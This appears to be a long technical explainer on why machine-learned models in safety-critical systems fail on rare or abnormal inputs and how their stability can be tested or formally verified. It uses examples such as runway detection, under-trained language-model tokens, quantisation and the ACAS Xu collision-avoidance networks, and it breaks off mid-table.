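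The argument holds only if rare kinds of example are collectively common and if one example helps with others of its kind. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this later in 2020. They estimated which images networks had memorised from standard collections, removed those images and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of images at random. Chen and colleagues' finding that ignoring the highest-loss tokens harms learning is consistent with this result, though the harm may have other causes too.

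Feldman's argument also concerns average accuracy, which counts all errors equally. In a landing system, memorising one image of a taxiway mislabelled as a runway could matter more than hundreds of small gains in accuracy. If a team has 50 rare images, having people check them all is better than filtering them automatically. Automatic filters suit material that no user needs the model to learn, such as one token repeated thousands of times.

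### Reweighting, augmentation and retraining

Even if a team keeps its rare examples, the model may still learn little from them, because 50 images contribute little to an average loss over 10,000. Researchers call this class imbalance when the rare examples belong to one category, but the same problem arises with a rare condition. Reweighting addresses it by multiplying the loss on rare examples. To give the 50 images the same total influence as the other 9,950, the team would weight each of them 199 times as heavily. If one of the 50 had a wrong label, its gradient would also be multiplied by 199, which could again disrupt a training step.

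Reweighting can also have little effect in large networks. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that the influence of the weights faded as training went on. A flexible enough network eventually fits every training example, common or rare, and a loss of almost zero is still close to zero when multiplied by a weight of 199. Some forms of regularisation, which keep the network from fitting the data so closely, restored part of the effect.

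Augmentation creates altered copies of existing images, such as by adding artificial rain or noise. It helps networks handle the alterations used in training, but often not others. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of image noise could beat people at recognising objects in images with that noise, yet still fail on another kind that looks very similar to the human eye.

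Training on unusual examples can make a model perform worse under other conditions. Dong Yin and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial training, which adds small changes to the training data chosen to mislead the model. It made image classifiers more resistant to noise and blur, but reduced their accuracy in artificial fog from about 86% to 55%. They argue that the training teaches the network to ignore fine detail, where noise appears, and rely more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs by gradually changing large areas of an image.

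Collecting new examples avoids some of these limits, because real images of low sun and rain contain variations that nobody would have thought to program. More varied data can also reduce the influence of chance. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 460 to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the number of fairness measures on which the random seed mattered more than the main design setting fell from 23 to 6 out of 30. Repeating the same 460 hours three times instead increased the differences between seeds.

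The side effects depend on how the team retrains. If it continues training an existing model on the new examples alone, the model may lose abilities that those examples don't require. Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2022) adapted a pretrained image model to new data by adjusting either all its parameters or only the last layer. Adjusting all of them gave 2% higher accuracy on data similar to the new data, but 7% lower accuracy on data from other distributions. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces such losses but makes training take longer.

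In the runway test with 100,000 images, the model made 500 errors in low sun and rain and 500 elsewhere. If retraining cut the errors in low sun and rain to 100 but raised those elsewhere to 1,000, overall accuracy would fall from 99% to 98.9%, although the model would have improved greatly where it was worst. Whether this would be progress depends on how dangerous the new errors are. Even if the number of errors elsewhere had stayed at 500, they might have been on different images. Sijie Yan and colleagues (2021) use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A team can find negative flips only by comparing the two models image by image.

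A single comparison can still mislead, because the retrained model differs from the old one in its random seed as well as its data. Ginjala and colleagues count a gap between two single runs as larger than seeds alone would usually produce only if it is at least 2.77 standard deviations. If accuracy in low sun and rain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an improvement of less than 11 points after one retraining could be luck. To find out, the team would have to train several copies with the new images and several without them.

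## Why does a finished model behave erratically on some inputs in operation?

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. After that, the model returns the same answer whenever it receives the same numbers on the same equipment. If it still seems erratic, the cause may be the numbers it receives, the function it has learned, or the software and hardware around it.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. A camera films the ground ahead, software prepares each image, and a neural network looks for signs. Further software confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of twelve images, and a controller then warns the crew. Pai's calculations assume that the camera works, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that the preparation adds nothing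 misleading. Each of these assumptions can fail in operation.

### Faults before the model

A neural network needs a number in every input position, so when a sensor delivers no reading, the software has to supply a value, often zero. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, which it will reach in two seconds. Its braking model uses the distance and the closing speed. If the radar briefly loses the closing speed and the software fills in zero, the input describes a car following another vehicle at a constant distance, one of the most common situations on the road. The model therefore doesn't brake, which would be correct if the closing speed really were zero.

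The meaning of a zero also depends on whether the software inserts it before or after rescaling the inputs, which engineers usually do by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a version of the runway system also uses altitude, with a mean of 500 feet and a standard deviation of 200. A zero inserted before rescaling represents an aircraft on the ground and becomes −2.5. A range check can catch this because the permitted minimum of 100 feet becomes −2. A zero inserted after rescaling represents the mean altitude of 500 feet, so it passes the check.

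Old readings can also look plausible. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network can be expected to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the twelve images. If the video freezes for half a second and the software repeats the last image, the network still receives sharp, normal pictures, but the freeze uses up about 40% of the available time.

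Wrong scaling can affect every input. Cameras commonly store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, while many models train on values from 0 to 1. If the installed software for such a model doesn't divide the brightness values by 255, the inputs are all 255 times too large.

### How small a change flips a decision

Correct inputs also vary a little, because of sensor noise or vibration. How much the output varies in response depends on how steep the model's function is. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the smallest K for which

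‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A model with this constant meets EASA's stability condition for any ε if δ = ε/K.

For a classifier, the margin matters too. This is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes the difference between its scores for "runway" and "no runway" as

g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1

Suppose a classifier answers "runway" when g(x, y) = 3x − 4y + 1 is positive. The Lipschitz constant of g is √(3² + 4²) = 5. At the input (1, 0.5), g is 2, so no change smaller than 2/5 = 0.4 can flip the answer. A move of 0.4 in the worst direction, to (0.76, 0.82), brings g to zero.

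Many tiny changes to an image can add up. Suppose g depends on 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is again 2. If every pixel shifts by 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 256, in the direction that lowers g, then g falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and the model is about to change its answer. If the shifts have random signs, they largely cancel out and g typically changes by only 0.02. Sensor noise resembles these random shifts, while an attacker looks for coordinated ones. Fog and glare probably lie in between, because they change many pixels together but aren't designed to mislead the model.

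A model's confidence doesn't reliably show how small a change in the input can flip its answer. With two classes, the usual formula for turning scores into a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), so a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the confidence to more than 99.9999%. But in the two-input example it also raises K from 5 to 50, so a change of 0.4 still flips the answer.

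Engineers can multiply the constants of a deep network's layers to get an upper limit on K. For ten layers that each have a constant of 2, the limit is 1,024. Such limits are often far above the true value, so proving what a real network tolerates takes more refined methods.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a different linear formula in each. Training data determine where the boundaries go, and so where the network's output bends. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve ReLUs to reproduce the curve x². The error was 0.399 with 5 training points and 0.052 with 150, although the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12. The additional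 data mainly improved the position of the bends. Corner cases have few training examples, so there are less data to determine where the bends should go.

The outermost regions extend to infinity. For almost any input x, once the multiplier α is large enough, αx stays in a single region, where each class's score changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical slopes there, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit as α increases, and the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If the gap between two classes is 0.5α, for instance, the confidence is 73% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 20.

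Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common way to make a model less confident, only moves this overconfidence farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues also show that the result depends on the type of network. In radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training examples, all classes become almost equally probable far from the data.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. But a preprocessing fault can push values past that maximum. For example, if the software doesn't divide pixel values by 255 when it should, the input is scaled by α = 255.

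Many newer networks use smoother units, such as GELUs. Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network diverged from the correct values on both sides, although a single GELU grows on one side and flattens out towards zero on the other.

Some inputs move away from the training data because time passes. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study networks that estimate the stage of the disease from a brain scan and its date. They prove that growth in one input is enough to make a network extremely confident, because the fixed inputs act like a constant added in the first layer. Their training data come from 2005 to 2008, and they report that the effect can appear just a few years after that period. The evidence from real patients is limited because their later test sets contain only 103 observations.

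*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency in eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved on average towards a constant. This constant is the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. Unusual inputs match the learned patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

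These results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input values grow without limit, whereas the rotated digits and sketches in Kang and colleagues' study stay within the normal range of brightness but contain less that the network recognises. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and their averages can hide individual images on which a model is confidently wrong.

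The constant answer a network falls back on can also be a confident one. For a classifier, it equals the class frequencies in the training data. If 90% of the training images contain a runway, a network that falls back on this constant reports a runway with 90% confidence when it receives an image of nothing recognisable. A model trained with squared error to predict the positions of the runway's corners would fall back on their average positions in the training data, which look reasonable.

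### Fog, blur and resized images

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur, weather and other disturbances to a standard set of photographs. *Edge Reliability Gap* credits it with making such tests a standard benchmark. Researchers now apply them to models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths. On unaltered images, the nine models in its main comparison correctly answered 85% to 91% of the questions in MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture.

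Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild alterations lowered performance by no more than one percentage point. But how bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of the drop. Strong darkening lowered performance by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. Image resizing, a routine preprocessing step, is therefore a possible source of failure.

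Molmo2-8B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 54.5% under the worst alteration. It scored 40% with no image, so the alteration removed about 70% of the benefit of having a picture. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the Qwen family, the worst loss was 26.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 29.4 points for one with 30 billion. All the models tested were open and of moderate size, and the strongest current systems may do better.

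In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the list of numbers into which a model encodes an image before another program uses it. Fog, blur and noise shifted these encodings in all six OpenAI and Meta models they tested, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the shift. Glass blur reduced the accuracy of one classifier by 9.4%. Many products can use the same encoder, so its weaknesses can affect all of them.

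*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which corruption also drew the encodings of different classes closer together. If this reduces the margin between classes, disturbances may combine, so faint noise that is harmless on a clear day could change the model's answer in fog. Artificial fog is only a rough substitute for real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

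### Words the model hardly saw in training

Developers of language models create one kind of abnormal input themselves when they give a model tokens that it rarely sees in training. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers, an embedding, for each token. Most tokenizers build this vocabulary by repeatedly joining frequent neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, but developers often train the model on a different sample. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's sample can therefore get its own token but hardly occur in training. Its embedding then stays close to its arbitrary starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the model may respond to the name with something unrelated.

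*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is named after one such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo looked for tokens with suspicious embeddings, then tested whether the model could repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The open models GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but the test confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. GPT-NeoX's developers had trained the tokenizer on the same data as the model, which probably explains much of the difference.

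As well as matching the data, it helps to choose vocabulary entries carefully. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that are built from the same text and share 90% of their vocabulary. The one that filled the remaining 10% with multi-word expressions produced far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding word fragments.

The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but takes "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. The paper classifies 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B as faulty, and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B. These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, largely because they include tokens that the model can't spell or whose letters it miscounts. Such errors can occur even with words that appear often in the training data.

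Their repair replaces a faulty token with smaller ones that spell the same text and leaves the model unchanged. It fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average across ten models. This is good evidence about the cause, because in those cases the model could handle the text once the tokenizer's output had changed. A cruder repair, deleting the rules that create the faulty tokens, fixed 37% of them in the Llama model but made 10% of its normal tokens fail. Deletion can do this because some normal tokens are built from faulty ones. In the Qwen model, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the faulty fragment "rastructure", so deleting the fragment also broke up the whole word.

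### From the trained model to the installed one

Converting a trained model for other hardware can change its answers even when the input stays the same. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because neighbouring representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Cima and colleagues explain that software libraries contain several versions of the same operation and choose the fastest for the hardware and data. The choice can also depend on how many inputs the computer processes in a batch, so an image may get a slightly different score when the computer is busy.

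Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals with the mean and spread of the current batch during training and with stored values in operation. If engineers forget to switch to the stored values when they convert the model, its answer for one image depends much more on the other images in the batch.

Quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, can cause errors specific to unusual inputs. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so a signal that ranges from 0 to 6 has steps of 6/255, or about 0.024. Engineers often set the range in advance by running the model on a sample of images. If glare on a wet runway later produces a signal of 15, which never occurred in the sample, the quantized model cuts it to 6. A range of 0 to 60 would avoid this, but the steps would grow to about 0.24, and scores of 3.10 and 3.15 would become equal. The software can instead recalculate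 the range for every input, which is slower, or engineers can simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its performance. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning cut an image classifier's calculations by about 30% while its error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. However, Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruned classifiers with nearly unchanged accuracy did disproportionately worse on a small group of atypical images.

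If conversion changes each score by at most ε, it can change the answer only when the margin between the two highest scores is no more than 2ε. With ε = 0.01, an image with a margin of 2 will keep its answer, but the answer could change for an image with a margin of 0.015. Comparing the two versions on ordinary test images doesn't establish the limit ε, because it has to hold for every input, including the glare image whose signal dropped from 15 to 6.

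### Flicker and lost tracks

Successive video images are never quite identical. If an object's score is close to the threshold for detection, faint noise can lift it above the threshold in one image and drop it below in the next, so the detection flickers on and off. Pai's system tolerates some flicker because it needs only six detections in twelve images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails to confirm it is

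P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The safety target is a failure in fewer than 0.02% of taxi operations, and Pai sets the limit for p at 10%. The formula and small variations on it give these results:

| Situation | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of a miss in each image, independently | 0.005% |
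| The same, but one of the twelve images never arrives | 0.03% |
| 20% chance of a miss in each image, independently | 0.4% |
| 10% chance that glare spoils all twelve images together | 10% |

In the last case the network still misses 10% of images on average, so it meets the limit for single images, but the system falls short of its safety target by a factor of 500. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement but not for verifying that a system meets it. Verification therefore needs realistic image sequences.

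The table also shows how a single abnormal input differs from a lasting shift in the distribution. A missing image makes failure about six times as likely, but only on that occasion. If signs fade over the years or a replacement camera produces darker images, each image may look normal, but the network misses the sign in more of them on every trip. Doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% makes failure almost 80 times as likely.

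Flicker is more harmful when the system has to estimate movement. A tracker links detections of the same object and calculates its speed from the changes in position. If a pedestrian is 5.00 metres to the side of the car's path and 4.86 metres a tenth of a second later, she is approaching the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about three and a half seconds. Suppose the network alternates between classifying her as a pedestrian and as a bicycle from one image to the next, and the tracker starts a new record whenever the class changes. The tracker then never has two positions in the same record to compare and may treat her as standing still. A fault of this kind contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

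### Errors that shape the next input

A model in a vehicle also influences what its camera will record next. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the loop with one equation:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e)))

Here x_t is the true state of the vehicle at time t, such as its position in the lane, and e stands for conditions such as fog. The perception model h estimates the state, the controller g sets the steering and braking, and f gives the next state. An error in h therefore changes the next state, which changes the next image.

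Whether the error grows depends on its form. Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane and at each step the controller corrects half of the offset that the model reports. If the model always reports 0.4 metres too much, the car settles 0.4 metres to one side. Now suppose the error grows with the offset, because the training images show few cars far from the centre, and the model reports −0.2d instead of d. The controller then steers the wrong way and the offset grows by 10% at each step. An offset of 0.2 metres becomes more than 1.3 metres after 20 steps, although the model's first error is only 0.24 metres.

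Miao and colleagues examined 45 simulated drives in which an automatic cruise control system violated a safety requirement. They left the controller unchanged but had it act on the most dangerous state consistent with the model's estimate. This prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 drives, which suggests that perception errors caused most of the violations.

### Is fragility a badly defined domain?

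Pai traces failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs to an earlier stage of development. When conventional flight software can't cope with an unusual input, aviation practice treats this as a gap in the requirements, because someone should have specified what the program does in that case. Pai argues that fragility in a learned model likewise stems from an inadequate definition of the ODD and its distribution. Developers should include aberrant and extreme inputs in the definition and count the resulting failures as part of the model's total error:

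total error = error from lack of robustness + error from imperfect generalisation

The argument fits several of the faults above well. A specification could define what the braking software does when the closing speed is missing, or set the last date for which the Alzheimer's model may make a prediction. For under-trained tokens, the vocabulary allows inputs that barely appear in the training data, so the definition and the data contradict each other.

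A better description of the operational design domain (ODD) helps less when the problem is small margins. Any sensible ODD would include an image of a dry runway at noon with faint sensor noise. If that noise flips the model's answer, the model's output changes too sharply around that image, and redescribing the domain won't fix that. Adding fog or blur to the ODD would at least oblige engineers to train and test for them. But Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that limits for fog or blur would be hard to choose, since the model may fail on an image that looks fine to a person.

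Rounding differences don't fit the argument that failures come from a badly defined operational design domain (ODD), because the same input produces different outputs. To cover feedback, the ODD would have to describe whole sequences of events, including situations that arise only from the system's own mistakes. If the definition were widened to cover every mechanism, any failure would count as a badly defined domain, and the diagnosis would no longer help engineers decide what to repair.

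The proposed sum would also hide rare failures, as any average does, so abnormal inputs would need a separate limit. In Pai's example, the limit on total error is 12.4%, so a model could fail on every abnormal input and still meet it if such inputs are rare enough.

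## Can a model's stability be proved?

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region. Programs called verifiers now produce such proofs for neural networks with millions of parameters. However, each proof covers only a small part of the operational design domain (ODD), and it applies only to the network, not to the whole vehicle that the network steers.

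### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input x if no input within distance ε of x changes its decision:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ decision(x′) = decision(x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed in the input, which EASA's stability formula calls δ. Most verifiers measure the change by how far any single input value moves at most. If ε is two brightness levels, every pixel may become up to two levels lighter or darker, independently of the others. An image of 10,000 pixels then has up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions, far too many to test.

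A proof covers all these versions, but only of that one image. Suppose a model has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. The region around one input has a volume of 0.02⁵, or about three billionths of the input space. A million proofs around different inputs would cover at most about 0.3% of the space. In the runway example, a proof for an image of a dry runway at noon doesn't extend to any image of glare on a wet one.

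Like stability in general, local robustness doesn't require the decision to be correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a model is both correct and provably robust.

### An interval through three neurons

A network small enough to check by hand has one input x and three neurons:

a = ReLU(x + 1)

b = ReLU(x)

y = a − b + 0.5

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs "runway" when y is positive. At x = 0, y is 1.5. To prove local robustness there with ε = 1, a verifier must show that y stays positive for every x from −1 to 1.

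The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest values of each neuron in turn. For y, it combines the lowest a with the highest b, then the highest a with the lowest b.

| Neuron | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The calculated range for y includes negative values, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. For y to equal −0.5, a would have to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and b would have to be 1, which happens only at x = 1. The ranges for a and b are exact, but they don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same x.

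This is over-approximation, meaning that the calculated range contains every possible output and some impossible ones. A positive lower limit would have been a valid proof of stability, but a negative one neither proves nor disproves it. The problem grows in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Tighter bounds and exact answers

The interval method is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. Other shapes keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Between x = −1 and x = 1, for example, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 or falls below the line x. Using these lines for b gives

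y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5

y ≤ (x + 1) − x + 0.5 = 1.5

These limits are exact, and the proof succeeds. The line at zero is also a valid lower limit for ReLU(x), but choosing it would have given a looser upper limit of 2.5 for y. In larger networks, the limits are usually somewhat wider than the true range, whichever lines the verifier chooses.

A solver instead searches for a counterexample, here an x between −1 and 1 for which y is zero or less. Each ReLU returns either its input or zero, and once the solver has fixed which of these each ReLU returns, only linear formulas remain. The ReLU in a always returns its input in this range. If the ReLU in b also returns its input, y is 1.5. If it returns zero, y is x + 1.5, which is at least 0.5. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the network is robust.

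Given enough time, such a search always reaches an answer. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of choices, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can skip most of them, because if the choices for a few ReLUs lead to a contradiction, every combination that includes those choices is ruled out.

The most successful tools combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. They calculate limits, and if the result is inconclusive, they split the problem and repeat the calculation on each part. In the example, splitting the range at x = 0 makes even the simple interval method work, giving 0.5 to 1.5 for the left half and 0.5 to 2.5 for the right. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear limits with branch and bound, running on graphics processors.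 One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026.

Reachability analysis calculates the set of all outputs a network can produce. For a network that steers a vehicle, the analysis feeds this set of commands into the equations of motion to get the set of possible next positions, then repeats. If the set never includes an unsafe position, the vehicle is safe for the whole period. Over-approximation accumulates here as well. If every step makes the set 10% too wide, it is almost seven times too wide after 20 steps.

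### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. The computer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this answer has a probability p above one half, it cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifts each pixel by about 1.5 brightness levels.

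The method works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the voting procedure and not to the original network. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the computer estimates p from a sample. Each decision takes many runs, which is a problem when a camera delivers many images a second.

### ACAS Xu: proofs about single networks

Much of the research on verification has used the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system originally used a table that engineers computed in advance. For each situation, the table gives a score to each of five commands: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Every second, the system issues the command with the lowest score.

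An early prototype used 45 networks, which reduced its size by a factor of 1,000. Each network covers one combination of the previous command (five options) and the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude (nine options). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and outputs five costs, for a total of 13,305 parameters.

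In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. The inputs this property covers form a much larger region than a typical neighbourhood in a robustness proof, but they still make up only about one part in 40 million of the input space.

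Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. The verification competition now uses 186 such queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Not every failure is a defect, because the competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues had exempted some networks from three of those four.

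### ACAS Xu: failure in the loop

All these queries concern a single run of a single network, but whether the drone avoids a collision depends on a long series of commands and on how it moves in response. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore examined the complete loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near-collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

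They began with the near-collisions and worked backwards. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous command. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the group's previous command. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks. If repeating these backward steps led to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

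This usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the drone had already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the system turned it back into that path and caused a near-collision.

Another encounter lasted more than two and a half minutes. The drone flew at 111 feet per second and the intruder came up behind it at 390. The following moments are from its last 17 seconds:

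| Time before near-collision | Distance | Angle to intruder | Previous command | New command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 5,131 feet | −179.3° | Weak left | Weak left |
| 16 seconds | 4,852 feet | 179.4° | Weak left | Strong right |
| 15 seconds | 4,573 feet | −177.4° | Strong right | Strong right |
| 0 seconds | 471 feet | 162.1° | Strong right | Strong right |

Between the first two rows, the direction to the intruder changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the angle wrapped round from almost −π to almost π. A second later the angle was negative again. By then the system had switched to the network used after a "strong right" command, and that network commanded "strong right" again.

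Bak and Tran call the wrap the likely cause. Symmetry could also explain it, since any system that treats left and right alike has to reverse its advice somewhere, and directly behind the drone is a natural place. Engineers could test which explanation is right by retraining the networks on the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump, and replaying the encounter.

Random simulation would probably have missed this failure. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. The slowest intruder in any near-collision flew at 928 feet per second, more than twice as fast as the one in the table.

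They also proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It doesn't cover the original system, which receives unrounded inputs, but engineers could build the rounding step into the product. The resulting system would behave much like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace.

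### When two commands cost almost the same

Suppose the command "weak left" has a cost of 100 and "strong right" has a cost of 101. The command changes if errors raise the first cost and lower the second by more than 1 in total, for example by 0.6 and 0.5. If the two errors are the same size, each must exceed 0.5, or about half a percent. Errors that raise both costs equally don't change the command.

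EASA says the aim for ACAS Xu is a model that fits the lookup table completely. A network that matches the table's costs only to within 1% could reverse the command wherever the two lowest costs are less than about 2% apart. The new command also determines which network runs next, so a brief error can have lasting effects.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The largest network in the competition's 2025 and 2026 collections is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its size overstates what the tools can do, because some of the queries let only a single pixel vary. The number of inputs and how far they can move often matter more than the number of parameters, as the best results from 2026 suggest:

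| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN, the winner, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the main part of the competition. Many of these were easy, since a deliberately simple tool, which first looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 46%. The simple tool found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so proving robustness is harder than refuting it.

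Training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, that were trained to resist changes to every pixel. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network had 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design had 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of 60,000 queries, and those attempts alone took about 35 days of computing.

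Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Language models have billions, so these tools are far from being able to prove that an entire language model is stable.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools tested in 2026 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. The runner-up, vibecheck, made none and settled 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

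Rounding is another difficulty. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that made a network fail on one computer but not on another. The 2026 organisers therefore judged every counterexample with the same software version, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still have no answer valid on all hardware. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, so a proof about the trained model may not hold for the inference model when the margin is tiny.

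### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO and IEC divide methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Applied to the runway model, they look like this:

| Method | Example | What success establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure accuracy on 500 images with low sun and rain | The likely failure rate in those conditions | The worst individual input |
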